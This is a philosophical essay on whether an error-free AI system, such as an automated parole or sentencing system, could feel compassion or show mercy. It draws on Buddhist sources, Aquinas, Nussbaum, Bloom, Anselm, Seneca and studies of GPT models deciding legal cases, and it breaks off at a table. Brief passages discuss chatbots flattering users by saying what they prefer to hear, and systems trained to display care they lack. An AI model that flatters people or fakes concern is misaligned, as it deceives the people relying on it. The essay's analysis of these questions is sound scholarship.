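Buddhist traditions describe compassionate beings who see things as they are. The reference entry *Karuṇā (Compassion)* explains that the Mahāyāna movement emerged about four centuries after the Buddha's death. Its followers came to see the Buddha as omniscient and infinitely compassionate. Their ideal was the bodhisattva, who understands that all persons and things are "empty", meaning roughly that they have no fixed core of their own, yet has immense compassion for them.

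84000's glossary entry on *snying rje chen po*, the Tibetan term for great compassion, quotes a scripture that describes it as kindness towards all beings "when there are actually no beings". This is puzzling, because if compassion depended on believing in beings who do not really exist, everyone who felt it would be deluded, and an error-free being could not feel it. That would be a stronger objection to the idea of a compassionate error-free system than any about fallibility, because compassion itself would be a mistake.

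Buddhist scholars disagreed about whether a Buddha's compassion was free of worldly impurity. The *Maha Prajnaparamita Sastra*, a treatise traditionally attributed to Nagarjuna, reports that the followers of Kātyāyana's system classed both great compassion and omniscience as impure and worldly. The treatise rejects this and holds that a Buddha's loving-kindness and compassion are pure.

One can answer the puzzle without settling that dispute. Someone who decides that a country is only its people and their arrangements still cares about a flood there, because the flood still drowns people. Similarly, a bodhisattva who decides that a person is not the fixed thing he seemed may still recognize that there is pain and wish it to end. Some East Asian Buddhists went further and said that a Buddha regards the suffering of others as his own because he knows that he and they are fundamentally the same.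 This is close to Aquinas's remark that we see a friend as another self, except that here the union comes from knowledge.

If that is right, an error-free being would have a reason to care, which the man thinking about lunch has failed to notice. But knowing the reason might not be enough to make it care. A person might accept that a stranger's headache is no different in kind from his own and still want to relieve only his own.

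Someone free from craving could also be compassionate. Buddhist Publication Society's *Detachment and Compassion* explains *virāga*, one of the main Buddhist words for detachment, as the absence of lust, desire and craving for existence. A person could lose all of these and still wish other people well, including wanting the prisoner to be comfortable. *Courageous Compassion* defines compassion as the wish for sentient beings to be free from suffering and its causes, and lists personal distress among the things people mistake for it. The 84000 glossary likewise says that great compassion has nothing to do with the sentimental feeling behind a phrase like "Oh, the poor creatures!"

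These texts describe an ideal and are not evidence that anyone has reached it. If awakening is something that deluded people achieve, the texts also do not describe a being that was free of delusion from the start. In that respect, a bodhisattva is like the man in Seneca who became blameless through doing wrong. But the texts give a reason to think that compassion survives the loss of delusion, since the wish for suffering to end does not depend on any false belief.

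### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2014), also separates compassion from distress. By "empathy" he mostly means sharing another person's feelings. If a close friend's child has drowned, an empathetic person tries to feel as much of the friend's anguish as possible. A compassionate person loves the friend and wants to help, but need not share the anguish.

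Bloom argues that empathy guides people badly. They feel more of it for those who are attractive or who share their ethnic or national background. They also feel far more for one person with a name and a story than for a hundred deaths reported as a statistic. A parole board that relied on empathy might do much more for one prisoner who wrote moving letters than for twenty who could not write.

Empathy can also exhaust the person who feels it. Bloom describes brain-scanning studies by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former scientist. When Ricard meditated on compassion for people who were suffering, the scans did not show the activity that usually appears when non-meditators think about others' pain. He said he felt warm and wanted to help. When he tried to share the suffering instead, that activity appeared, and he said the experience soon became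 intolerable. One expert meditator is a very small sample, but Singer and her colleagues also trained other people in either empathy or compassion. Empathy training made them feel worse, even about everyday situations, while compassion training increased their positive emotions and altruism.

Bloom does not think people should get rid of empathy. He accepts that people in laboratory studies are more likely to help someone after researchers prompt them to empathise. He compares empathy to anger, which he would want his own child to be capable of, as long as reason and concern for others kept it in check.

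Much of his argument is about human failings that an error-free system would not have. If such a system could feel the prisoner's pain, it would not let that feeling distort its judgment of other people's pain, and it might not burn out. His point that someone can feel concern without sharing another person's feelings is more useful here. An older relative of his, who has cancer, gets the most from doctors who are calm when he is anxious and confident when he is uncertain. The relative does not think these doctors care less because they are not frightened for him.

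Concern can be too distant, though. Bloom also counts a person as compassionate if they value others' lives "in the abstract" and give to famine relief for that reason. Such a donor does a great deal of good, but a system that valued the prisoner only as one life among eight billion would not care about him the way his sister does. Bloom seems to recognise this when he discusses friendship. He says that it would be unnerving if someone he loved never flinched at his suffering, and that a person who loves him should worry about his misfortunes, whether or not she mirrors his feelings.

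### Vulnerable in the person of another

A critic could say that the flinch undermines the argument, because only someone who can be hurt will flinch. Nussbaum writes that a compassionate person must "make herself vulnerable in the person of another". She also says that a god who became attached to mortals would become somewhat needy, and so similar to them. Aquinas traces all pity to a defect. Perhaps both make weakness part of compassion again after claiming that compassion doesn't need it.

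The objection is weaker against Aquinas's account of pity that comes from love. In such pity, the defect belongs to the person who suffers, and the person who loves him regards it as her own. The prisoner's sister can regard his illness as her own even though her pancreas is healthy. God can pity in this way without lacking anything, because the defect belongs to the people he pities.

Nussbaum concedes more, but she reverses Aristotle's order. Aristotle thinks an onlooker feels pity because he already senses that he is exposed to harm. Nussbaum thinks the onlooker cares first, and that caring exposes her to a harm that could not have affected her before. A woman with no children becomes open to losing a child only when she comes to love one, and she did not need that vulnerability beforehand in order to love. So nobody could rule out compassion in the error-free system in advance because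 it lacks this kind of vulnerability. The system would become vulnerable if it came to care about the prisoner. If it never did, the reason to conclude that it lacked compassion would be that it did not care.

The critic might reply that a being with nothing of its own to lose has only a calm "humane concern" for people, which falls short of compassion. Nussbaum accepts this description of the Stoic sage. The Stoics thought hunger, illness and bereavement were not important losses, and she cites the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, who advised treating other people's sufferings like those of a child who has lost a toy. We console the child, but we do not think anything very bad has happened. In her view, a god who thinks human losses are important is different, and can be upset.

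How an error-free system would respond to the prisoner depends on whether the Stoics were right about suffering. If they were, the system would know it, and the prisoner could expect the sort of comfort people give a child upset over a toy. If a painful death away from one's family is as bad as most people think, the system could not share the sage's calm, because that calm rests on a mistake.

Caring makes us vulnerable because things can go badly for someone we care about and we may be unable to prevent it. This vulnerability comes from the limits of our power, so it does not require the capacity to err. A mother whose son has an incurable leukaemia may have every fact right and may have chosen the best treatment at every stage. She will still grieve, and because she understands his illness, she cannot have the false hope that might have comforted her for a while. An error-free system would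 be in a similar position. It could send the prisoner to his sister's house, but it could not cure him. If it also cared about the shopkeeper's daughter, it could not release him without distressing her.

The system's compassion is in one way easier to explain than God's, because the system has no more power over pancreatic cancer than the prison doctor has. An all-powerful God could have prevented suffering, so it is hard to see how suffering could upset his plans. This may be why believers disagree about whether he feels sorrow.

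Caring can lead to error by distorting judgment, but it does not seem to require that distortion. The Roman historian Sallust remarked that people who deliberate should be free from anger and pity, because these make it hard to see the truth. Aquinas answers that this is true of pity that reason does not regulate, and that pity can move a person while leaving justice intact. A mother who insists that her son could not have committed a crime illustrates Sallust's point. But other mothers know that their sons are guilty, say so in court, and visit them every week for twenty years, and they do not seem to love their sons any less than mothers who believe their sons are innocent.

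It is hard to say what the possibility of error contributes to such a mother's compassion, though a critic might insist that it matters. If we learned that she could never have believed the alibi, because she always knew when her son was lying, we would have no reason to think that she visited him for any worse motive.

For a system to be vulnerable in Nussbaum's sense, the prisoner's death would have to matter to it as a bad thing in its own life as well as in his. It is harder to say what would make this true of a system, since failing to reach a goal, as a chess program does when it loses, is not enough. Aquinas's account of God requires less, since a will can be set against someone's suffering, out of love for that person, without being disturbed when the suffering comes. On the night the prisoner dies at his sister's house, a system that had cared about him would have something to grieve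 over on Nussbaum's account, while on Aquinas's it could have wanted his good until the end and feel no grief.

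## Whether a machine could understand and care

Nussbaum and Aquinas disagree about whether compassion has to hurt, but on both accounts a compassionate being must care about the person who suffers. Many people who doubt that a machine could be compassionate think it could never care. Their objection applies however accurate the machine is. If engineers made the parole system misjudge every third case, it would be no closer to caring about anyone.

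At a Harvard event about chatbots, the philosopher Carissa Véliz objected that "there is no one there on the other side of the screen", according to Harvard Gazette's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring* (2026). She also called chatbots "the ultimate bullshitters", because they care about nothing, do not track the truth and say whatever people prefer to hear. An error-free system would track the truth, and it would tell a governor that her plan was cruel even if she wanted praise for it. The complaint about flattery would not apply to such a system, but there might still be no one there who understood or cared.

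### Doctors who worry with their patients

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". They distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) from emotional empathy (being moved by it) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). They expect machines to become good at recognising feelings, but psychopathic patients are also good at this and can use it to manipulate people without remorse.

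A good doctor, in their account, imagines what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, and her own emotional response guides her through the conversation. This improves treatment. A patient may say anxiously that his headache "just kept coming back", and explain what frightens him only once he senses that the doctor has grasped why it matters. Patients follow only about half of the medical advice they get, but they follow more when they trust the doctor, and they trust her more if she seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients cope better after a diagnosis if they feel that their doctor is emotionally present when she gives it.

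All these benefits depend on what the patient senses, so they show only that it helps to have a doctor who seems to care. Montemayor and colleagues rely on two further arguments to claim that a machine cannot care.

One argument, about how people understand each other, starts from Wittgenstein's point that nobody notices her own head hanging and concludes that she must be sad. On this argument, people don't usually understand someone else's sadness by comparing his face with their own and drawing an inference either. They resonate with him, as if something were happening to them, and this guides what they imagine. A machine, on this view, can only infer. People may well usually understand each other this way, but that does not show that there is no other way. The prisoner's sister can tell at a glance that he is frightened. A nurse from another country, who finds his manner hard to read,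 may have to work it out from what he says and how little he eats, and she could care about his fear just as much.

The other argument, from Montemayor and colleagues, is that AI systems don't select information with any intention to help. A doctor may pick out what matters from a mass of information because she wants to help. Without that intention, they argue, AI systems can only "accidentally" care for people, and relying on them leaves too much to luck.

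If "accidentally" means that the next answer could easily be wrong, the argument does not apply to an error-free system. But something can help a person reliably without helping him for his own sake. A thermostat that never fails keeps a hospital ward warm all winter without any concern for the patients. To show that every machine is like the thermostat, Montemayor and colleagues would have to show that no machine could have a motive to help. They mostly support this by describing AI as applying rules and general representations to a patient's data. That may describe many systems accurately without ruling out that someone could build a machine with such a motive.

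It is hard to tell what they think a machine would lack. They root empathy in biological experience but deny that their argument depends on "qualia", the felt quality of experience. They say the patient has to feel something, but the doctor does not need any particular feeling, as long as she is an emotional being whose attention follows the patient's changes of mood. They would therefore reject even a conscious machine made of silicon, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation that directs a doctor's attention. But if that motivation is what matters, they need to explain why only living tissue could supply it.

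They also remark that compassion and sympathy, as "relatives of empathy", might be reproducible in AI. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI has no intention to help, because without that intention it would have no compassion either. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* notes that motivational empathy is often called compassion, and says that AI "at least in its current form" lacks both motivational and emotional empathy. This claim is more cautious, and a new kind of system could overturn it.

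Montemayor and colleagues use the word "immoral" in their conclusion to refer mainly to deception. For example, a person with dementia might believe that a machine really worries about her. They are less concerned about patients who know they are talking to a machine and use it as a sort of smart journal, but they object to calling this empathy, because hospitals short of money could use the label to justify giving patients less time with people.

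An error-free system would not deceive anyone when deceiving them was wrong, so if it felt nothing for the prisoner, it would not tell him its heart was breaking. Honesty might deprive some patients of the benefit of feeling cared about. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) says people consider that feeling essential in mental health therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, but not with a care assistant. The prisoner mainly needs a decision, so he might lose less by learning the truth than a patient in therapy would.

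Some researchers think these requirements are too demanding for machines. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and says that AI can plausibly meet this definition. But the definition doesn't require caring about the patient. A fraudster who recognizes that people are lonely and warmly tells them so would also meet it.

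### The compassion illusion

In *The compassion illusion*, an opinion article with no new data, Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph (2025) use the title phrase for the mistake of believing that a system shares an emotion when it only recognizes it. They say machines lack "intentionality, embodiment, and moral participation".

The article uses "intentionality" to mean that a conscious mind directs itself towards another person and is willing to enter into what that person feels. It argues that a chatbot can identify sadness but cannot feel sorrow, and that its comforting words come from probabilities and have no moral purpose behind them. This objection relies on the chatbot's lack of conscious experience, a premise Montemayor and colleagues said they did not need. The article hardly explains why a body is necessary. A defender might say that sorrow partly consists of a tight throat and a heavy chest,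 though Nussbaum doubts that compassion requires any such feeling.

Moral participation means recognising that another person's pain demands something of you, and being answerable for how you respond. According to Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph, a machine "performs understanding without the burden of obligation". In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that handing grave decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She has in mind people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to those they decide about. If Susienka is right, the governor might owe the prisoner her own decision, however accurate the system is. But the governor could owe him that even if the system cared about him, just as a father who promised to visit his son in hospital should not send a kind neighbour instead.

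Parts of *The compassion illusion* are closer to the argument from fallibility. Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph say that human trust rests on vulnerability and mutual risk, whereas machines never misinterpret anyone or withdraw their affection. They worry that people who get used to this will find real people, "who are fallible and emotionally limited", inadequate. Existing chatbots often misinterpret people. Even if one never did, its effect on how users see other people would not show that it lacked compassion. A girl whose grandmother is endlessly patient may find her classmates trying, but that is no reason to think her grandmother does not love her.

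The article describes how systems turn faces, voices and text into numbers, estimate an emotional state from them and match it with a suitable response. It concludes that the system "does not feel". A description of the mechanism cannot settle this by itself, since one could also describe a nurse's kindness as cells exchanging chemicals. But the mechanism does give us a reason to discount what a chatbot says about its feelings. Engineers train chatbots on human writing, which is full of sympathy, so a chatbot would probably produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it cared. In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the doctor John Lantos says that a well-trained language model combines fluent expressions of empathy with "zero moral engagement".

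*Why care resists coding*, a paper on the ethics of care, argues that simulated empathy bypasses the embodied responsiveness that caregiving requires. It draws on the idea that all human beings are vulnerable throughout their lives. Like Seneca's remarks on mercy, that idea explains why people need care, but not what qualities a caregiver must have.

Objections that a machine cannot understand or care tend to compare it with an attentive professional. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, found 29 that raised empathy or the lack of humanness. One respondent in a study among psychiatrists said that being offered a robot would make them feel lonely. But the review also cites Uusitalo and colleagues, who observe that not every professional has the human touch that people fear losing. This observation matters to a patient whose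 doctor does not care, although it does not show that a machine does.

### Building compassion from its parts

Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, propose to build compassion piece by piece. They start from a 2016 review by Strauss and colleagues, which identifies five elements:

1. recognising suffering;
2. understanding that suffering is universal in human life;
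3. feeling for the person in distress;
4. tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that result;
5. acting, or being motivated to act, to relieve the suffering.

Software can already identify some emotions from faces, voices and posture, although it often needs context to interpret them. Graves and Compson think that getting it to identify suffering would take a lot of work, but not obviously more than language processing or self-driving cars took. They want a system to understand that suffering is universal so that it does not relieve one person's suffering by greatly increasing other people's. In the parole case, it would also have to consider the shopkeeper's daughter.

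Feeling for the person is harder, and Graves and Compson describe two ways to approach it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI must be fully empathetic to avoid sociopathic behaviour and may need at least a proxy for suffering. A compassionate system would then have to resonate with the prisoner's distress and withstand it well enough to help him. Engineers could instead start with the motive to help. How people feel about an event depends on what they want, so motivation may be more fundamental than feeling. Graves and Compson adopt an account from compassion research in which a motive needs a way to detect the right signal, here suffering, and a way to respond to it.

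A fire sprinkler also detects a signal and responds to it. It may save a family's lives, but nobody thinks it cares about them. Defenders of the motive-first approach therefore need to explain what else a system must have before its response counts as concern, which is roughly what their critics were already asking for.

Graves and Compson also answer the charge that a machine lacks some inner essence that human beings have, by pointing out that Buddhism denies human beings have one. In the Buddhist view, what we call a self is a changing combination of body, feelings of liking and disliking, perception, will and consciousness, and they see no reason why a machine could not develop any of these. They say that AI has made some progress on all but consciousness, and that a machine still lacks the sense of being an experiencing subject. They may overstate this progress. Their example for feelings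 is affective computing, which mostly identifies other people's feelings, and software can detect that someone is in pain without itself disliking anything. Still, their reply means that a critic cannot just assume that people have a soul or fixed self and machines do not.

Graves and Compson are proposing research, and they acknowledge that the field lacks definitions precise enough to build from and a platform for developing and evaluating compassionate AI. Muthukumar (2025) later developed a "Chatbot Compassion Quotient" to test the wording of answers. Participants rated answers from ChatGPT and Claude as more empathetic than those of health professionals, perhaps partly because of their length. If a longer answer can raise the score, the test measures how compassionate a text seems to its reader. *In praise of empathic AI* leaves aside whether the system producing such texts understands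 or cares. It discusses only "expressions of empathy", and asks when they help people and when they might do damage.

Patients seem to judge care largely by what doctors do. Graves and Compson cite a study by Baguley and colleagues of what patients regarded as caring by their doctors. Patients most often mentioned listening and paying attention, then following up and running tests. Body language and empathy came sixth out of seven. A machine could do much of that list without feeling anything. But these patients were describing human doctors. When a doctor calls on a Sunday about a test result, her patient considers it caring partly because of why he thinks she called.

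A machine that does what is ethically best without feeling anything might be enough for anyone who only wants the prisoner treated rightly, but the prison accountant could do as much without compassion. *Not just for therapy chatbots the case for compassion in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more ambitious claim that compassion, including an emotional component, is a key part of morality in both people and AI systems. It accepts that feelings such as anguish at the sight of a starving child can interfere with impartiality.

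If good moral judgment requires feeling, an error-free system must have feelings, because otherwise it would get some moral questions wrong. If good moral judgment does not require feeling, the system might get every question right and feel nothing. So we cannot tell whether the system feels anything just by supposing that it never errs.

### Signs that a system cares

People cannot inspect each other's feelings either, but they usually find out who cares about them, for instance by noticing whether the concern lasts. If the accountant asks the parole system for a recommendation that will save money, the sister asks it to be kind, and it tells each of them what they want to hear, it has no concern of its own. A system that cared about the prisoner would give his pain the same importance whoever asked and however they put the question, unless they told it something new. Its consistent aim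 would also have to be someone's good, since a chess program is perfectly consistent about trying to win.

People who care also pay attention to the particular person. Lantos describes the writer Leslie Jamison, who worked as a "medical actor" in student examinations and graded the students' empathy. The criteria rewarded shallow expressions of understanding, such as saying that something must be really hard, and to her these felt worse than nothing. She thought empathy "requires inquiry as much as imagination". Lantos describes a similar idea, moral empathy, which means responding to how the other person understands his own suffering and letting that change what you do. The prisoner might be less afraid of death itself than of dying before he has apologised to the shopkeeper's daughter. A system that cared would try to find this out, and might then ask the daughter whether she would accept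 a letter from him.

We also judge whether people care by what they give up. A governor who stays until midnight to read the prisoner's file misses dinner with her children, but a computer gives up nothing by running that late. A system can give something up only if it is trying to get something else. Suppose the prison service scores it on how many files it clears each day, and it works towards a target of a hundred. If it stops at sixty one day because it is still looking for a doctor who will treat the prisoner at his sister's house, it has put him ahead of its target, though it may not mind falling short.

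A sacrifice is evidence of concern, but the person it benefits may not want it. Graves and Compson cite research in Japan by Aronsson, who found that some elderly patients prefer care from robots because it does not make them feel obliged to give anything in return.

A company could train a system to display all these signs without the system caring about anyone. The signs would be more convincing if they appeared in situations the company had not foreseen, or when caring about someone worked against what the company wanted. Researchers might also examine the system's internal activity. In a language model, they can sometimes find a pattern that corresponds to an idea, then strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

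Researchers might find such a pattern in a parole model, one that becomes active whenever a file describes someone in pain. If suppressing it stopped the model from looking for ways to relieve the pain, this would be better evidence than the model's statements about itself, because it would show that the model's representation of pain affects what it does. But the cruel guard also keeps track of who is in pain, so researchers would need to know whether the pattern leads the model towards relieving pain across many different situations, including ones where its training had rewarded something else.

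Even then, they would not have shown that the model felt anything. A novelist's notebook can contain a detailed account of grief without feeling any. How much this matters depends on which objection one accepts. Montemayor and colleagues say that the giver of empathy needs no particular feeling, so evidence of a working motive to help in a machine should matter somewhat to them. Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph require consciousness, so for them such evidence could not be enough.

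### What the designers left out

A system can take into account only what its design allows. In *A quality of mercy is not trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) studied a project at a Canadian hospital to develop AI for scheduling operations. They followed the development from within and compared the scheduling that the designers imagined with what staff actually did.

The designers imagined scheduling as a predictable, rule-based process centered on the surgeons. In practice, it was fluid, involved dealing with patients, and required staff to use ethical discretion. Bhardwaj and Faraj found that early decisions about how to represent the work limited what the AI could support. They call the result "epistemic foreclosure", meaning that the design excluded important ethical matters too soon.

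Suppose an old man is booked for a hip operation on Monday, but his wife, who is nearly blind, can get a lift to the hospital only on Thursdays. A clerk who hears this on the phone moves him to Thursday. A scheduling system that has data only on surgeons, operating rooms and the length of each operation leaves him on Monday. It fails to account for his wife because nobody gave it a way to do so, and better arithmetic would not correct that.

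Whether the system has made an error depends on its job. If its job is to fill the operating rooms efficiently, the Monday appointment may be flawless. If its job is to treat patients well, the appointment is an error, because an error-free system would have asked about the man's family. Similarly, a parole system might assess tumours and the risk of new crimes without error and still have no information about the prisoner's sister. The people who commission a system therefore help decide how much compassion its accuracy could include.

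## Mercy when the rules have been applied without mistake

Suppose the parole system takes into account the prisoner's sister, the daughter's letter and everything else that bears on the case, and weighs all of it correctly. Such a system may be unable to show him mercy. If his illness means that he ought to go home, release is what he is due, so granting it is not mercy. If he ought to stay in prison, releasing him would be a mistake, which the system cannot make.

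Human judges face the same puzzle, and their capacity for error does not seem to solve it. Suppose a soft-hearted judge misjudges what a robber deserves and sends him home early, and the robber is grateful. If mercy were this kind of mistake, an error-free system could never show it. But mercy would then be bad judgment that happens to benefit prisoners, and it would be hard to explain why anyone admires it.

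### Anselm on sparing the wicked

In *Proslogium*, the eleventh-century theologian Anselm asks God how a wholly just God can give everlasting life to someone who deserves eternal death. Kindness alone does not answer this, because a wholly just being does nothing unjust, even to be kind.

In one of his answers, Anselm argues from God's goodness that it is just for God to spare the wicked. He reasons that it is better to be good to both the wicked and the righteous than to the righteous alone, and that it is just for God to be as good as anyone can conceive. He also argues that if it were unjust for God to pity the wicked, God ought not to pity them, since nobody ought to do what is unjust. Anselm thinks it impious to suppose that God ought not to pity them, so he concludes that God pities them justly.

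A parallel to the shorter argument applies to the error-free system. If the system releases the prisoner, releasing him was not wrong, because the system cannot choose wrongly. This shows that the release was permissible, but not that the prisoner had a right to it, and it does not explain to the shopkeeper's daughter why the system was allowed to release him.

Anselm argues that God acts justly when he punishes the wicked, because they deserve it, and also when he spares them, because sparing them fits his own goodness, though they deserve punishment. The reason for mercy therefore lies in the one who gives it. A landlady might let a lodger off three months' rent because he is ill and she is fond of him. Her kindness is a good reason to do so, but it doesn't entitle him to keep the money, and she would not have wronged him by asking for it.

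Anselm says that no reasoning can explain why God saves some people and condemns others who are equally wicked. He holds that only what God wills is just. Nobody should say that about a machine, which counts as error-free because its choices match what is right. If people began to call a decision right because the system had made it, any system would be error-free once they agreed not to question it. So if the system frees one of two dying prisoners and keeps the other, the second man's family can fairly ask what the difference was.

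### Whether a judge has anything to forgive

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy restated the puzzle for the courts in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which he wrote with Jean Hampton. People often call a judge merciful when she takes account of a defendant's wretched childhood. Murphy points out that if the childhood affects what the man deserves, a judge who considers it is being just, and more careful than one who ignores it. If it does not affect what he deserves, a judge who shortens his sentence out of pity is neglecting the duty of her office.

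Murphy thinks mercy fits more clearly in private law. Someone who has lent a friend £500 may forgive the debt without injustice, because the right to the money was hers to give up. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia asks Shylock for mercy because he holds the bond. A judge in a criminal court has no such right to give up. She enforces rules on behalf of other people, and it is not obvious that she may be generous with what belongs to them.

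The prisoner seems to owe his punishment to the public, not to the shopkeeper's daughter, because the state would have prosecuted him even if she had begged it not to, and a kinder letter from her would not free him. If he owed the punishment to her, the system could not forgive that debt after she refused, however good its judgment. But the public can give up part of what it is owed, for example by passing a law that lets an official release dying prisoners. An official who uses that power is not neglecting her duty, because the public gave it to her for this purpose.

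### When more than one decision is right

Such a law allows the system to release a dying man but does not require it to. Mercy depends on being entitled to be harsh without being obliged to be. If justice allows several outcomes, the system can choose the gentlest without making a mistake. The puzzle arises from assuming that justice allows only one.

Some theories of punishment leave this kind of room. *Iudicium ex Machinae* (Thomsen, 2020), a chapter on automated sentencing, cites several writers who treat what an offender deserves as an upper limit on his sentence. If a robber deserves at most fourteen years and desert sets no minimum, a judge can give him ten without giving less than justice requires, although she may still have to consider public safety or the example the sentence sets.

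The prisoner's pain could make release a good thing to do without making refusal wrong. Many people think that we do not always have to do what the balance of reasons favours. If a woman has a free Saturday and a friend who is moving house could use some help, his need is a good reason to help him. She would be kind to go, but she does nothing wrong if she stays in bed with a novel. A critic who thinks that we must always follow the balance of reasons could object that if the system weighs every reason and the prisoner's pain tips the balance towards release, refusing would be an error, so the system would not be free to choose either.

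Those who hold that we must always do what is best, as many utilitarians do, will reject the example. On their view, leniency is either compulsory or wrong, so neither human judges nor the system can show mercy. Compassion is still possible, because a nurse who is obliged to give a patient his morphine can give it because she cares about him, and a judge who was bound to release the prisoner could do so for his sake.

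Perhaps the system would always choose the gentlest decision open to it, and after a few hundred releases, dying prisoners would start to expect release. Release could still be a gift, though someone might object that a gift nobody is ever refused is no longer one. A baker who gives away her unsold bread every evening is being generous, even when people have come to expect it. They have no right to the bread, though they would be upset if she stopped, and they might have grounds for complaint if she had let them plan their suppers around it.

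Because accuracy does not settle which permissible decision the system makes, something else has to. Imagine two error-free systems. One releases dying men wherever the law and morality leave the choice open. The other keeps them in wherever the choice is open, because it prefers full prisons. Neither makes a mistake, and only the first could be merciful, provided that it acts out of concern for the men. (If a preference for full prisons is itself a moral failing, then the second system was not error-free, and it would have to find a better reason or toss a coin.)

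### Seneca's wise man

Seneca thought that a judge who never errs could be clement, even if justice left him no leeway. In the second book of *On Clemency*, he describes the Stoic wise man, who always judges correctly and never does what he should not. Seneca says this man feels no pity and grants no pardons, but is still clement.

Seneca defines pity as distress at the sight of other people's misery, and he regards this distress as a sickness of the mind. He argues that the wise man needs a clear head to help anyone, so he helps people who weep but does not weep with them. He gives a hand to the shipwrecked and shelter to the exile, restores a son to his crying mother, and will even bury a criminal's body.

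For Seneca, to pardon someone is to let them off a punishment that is due. The wise man never pardons, because he never leaves undone what he ought to do. But Seneca says the wise man gives people what they hope to get from a pardon, in a more honourable way. He may let one offender off with a warning because the man is young enough to reform, and leave another unharmed because the man was deceived or drunk. In Seneca's account, a clement judge decides by what is fair and good and is not tied to a legal formula. He does nothing less than justice requires, and he regards his decision as the most just one available.

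For Seneca, then, mercy departs only from the formula, not from justice. The rule might prescribe twenty years for a killing during a robbery, and the wise man would see that this sentence is now wrong for this prisoner. Murphy could fairly reply that Seneca has described justice and called it mercy, because releasing the dying man isn't merciful if he is due his release.

Seneca's account still matters to the prisoner, who may not care which word people use. It shows that a judge who never errs need not be rigid, because it can be a mistake to follow the rule. Seneca's wise man could also have compassion without distress, although his Stoic view of illness and bereavement might keep him from seeing how much trouble someone is in.

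### Programming a just sentence

Thomsen has more faith in formulas. He imagines an algorithm that takes in the facts of a case and produces a sentence, which the court carries out. People would still make many decisions. Prosecutors would choose the charges, and a judge would tell the algorithm whether there were mitigating circumstances.

He considers the objection that every case is unique, so no program could take account of everything relevant. He agrees that every case has endless features, including the offender's hair colour and the temperature in Marrakesh at the time of the crime, but says that hardly any of them matter to the sentence. Moral reasons determine which ones do, and a theory of just sentencing identifies those features, so programmers who have the theory can build them in. He also thinks computers are better than people at weighing many factors at once. People take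 mental shortcuts and make up reasons afterwards, whereas a computer can apply any number of weights.

Thomsen does not want to train the algorithm on past sentences. A program can learn to predict rain from old weather records because the records show whether it rained. Court records show what sentence each offender received, but they do not show whether it was just. He thinks courts often punish far too severely, so a program that learned from them would repeat their injustices more consistently. Programmers should instead write the moral theory into the algorithm by hand. He then argues as follows:

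1. Well-designed automated sentencing would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest.
3. So, other things being equal, courts should use well-designed automated sentencing.

Thomsen cites Dagan and Baron's chapter *The Compassionate Computer: Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* to illustrate how such a program could handle mercy. One can imagine a simple version in which the judge ticks a box marked "terminal illness" and the algorithm takes two years off the sentence. But if terminal illness warrants a two-year reduction under the correct theory, every offender with a terminal illness is due that reduction, and granting it is justice rather than mercy. To leave room for mercy, the program would have to produce a range, say from eight years to ten, and somebody or something would have to choose a sentence within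 it. If the human judge chooses, any mercy comes from her rather than from the program.

A further problem is that people disagree about which theory of just sentencing is correct. Thomsen thinks that designers could deal with this by maximising "expected moral choiceworthiness", which means scoring each decision under every theory and weighting each score by how likely the theory is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers are 60 per cent confident in a theory on which releasing a dying prisoner is slightly wrong and scores −2. They are 40 per cent confident in another on which it is very good and scores 8. Refusal scores zero on both. Release then has an expected score of

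0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 8 = 2,

so the designers should choose it, although they think it is probably wrong. (The sum makes sense only if both theories' scores are on the same scale, which is hard to establish.)

This is one way fallibility could make people more lenient. A judge who suspects that her views on punishment are too severe may go easy on a defendant in case she is wrong. A system that knew which theory of punishment was correct would have no such reason. But the judge's caution is not compassion, because she could act on it without caring about the defendant. With different scores, the same calculation would favor a harsher sentence than she thinks right, and she could follow it just as well.

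Thomsen defends automated sentencing in theory, but concludes that it may be better not to try it because he worries about "penal populism", the political pressure for harsher punishment. A government that wanted votes could raise every sentence in the country by changing a few numbers in a program.

### Language models and human judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment, and compared its decisions with theirs. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, the model received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant law and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to say whether it would uphold the lower court's decision.

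The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetically portrayed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

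Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem in *Silicon Formalism*, which Computertrends describes. They repeated an experiment from Spamann and Klerman's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law should apply to a car accident. Critics of modern American law on this question had predicted that vague standards would let judges decide in biased ways.

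The researchers varied where the accident happened, whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, and whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and look for the state with the most significant relationship to the case. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that Spamann and Klerman took that to be the state where both parties lived.

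| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
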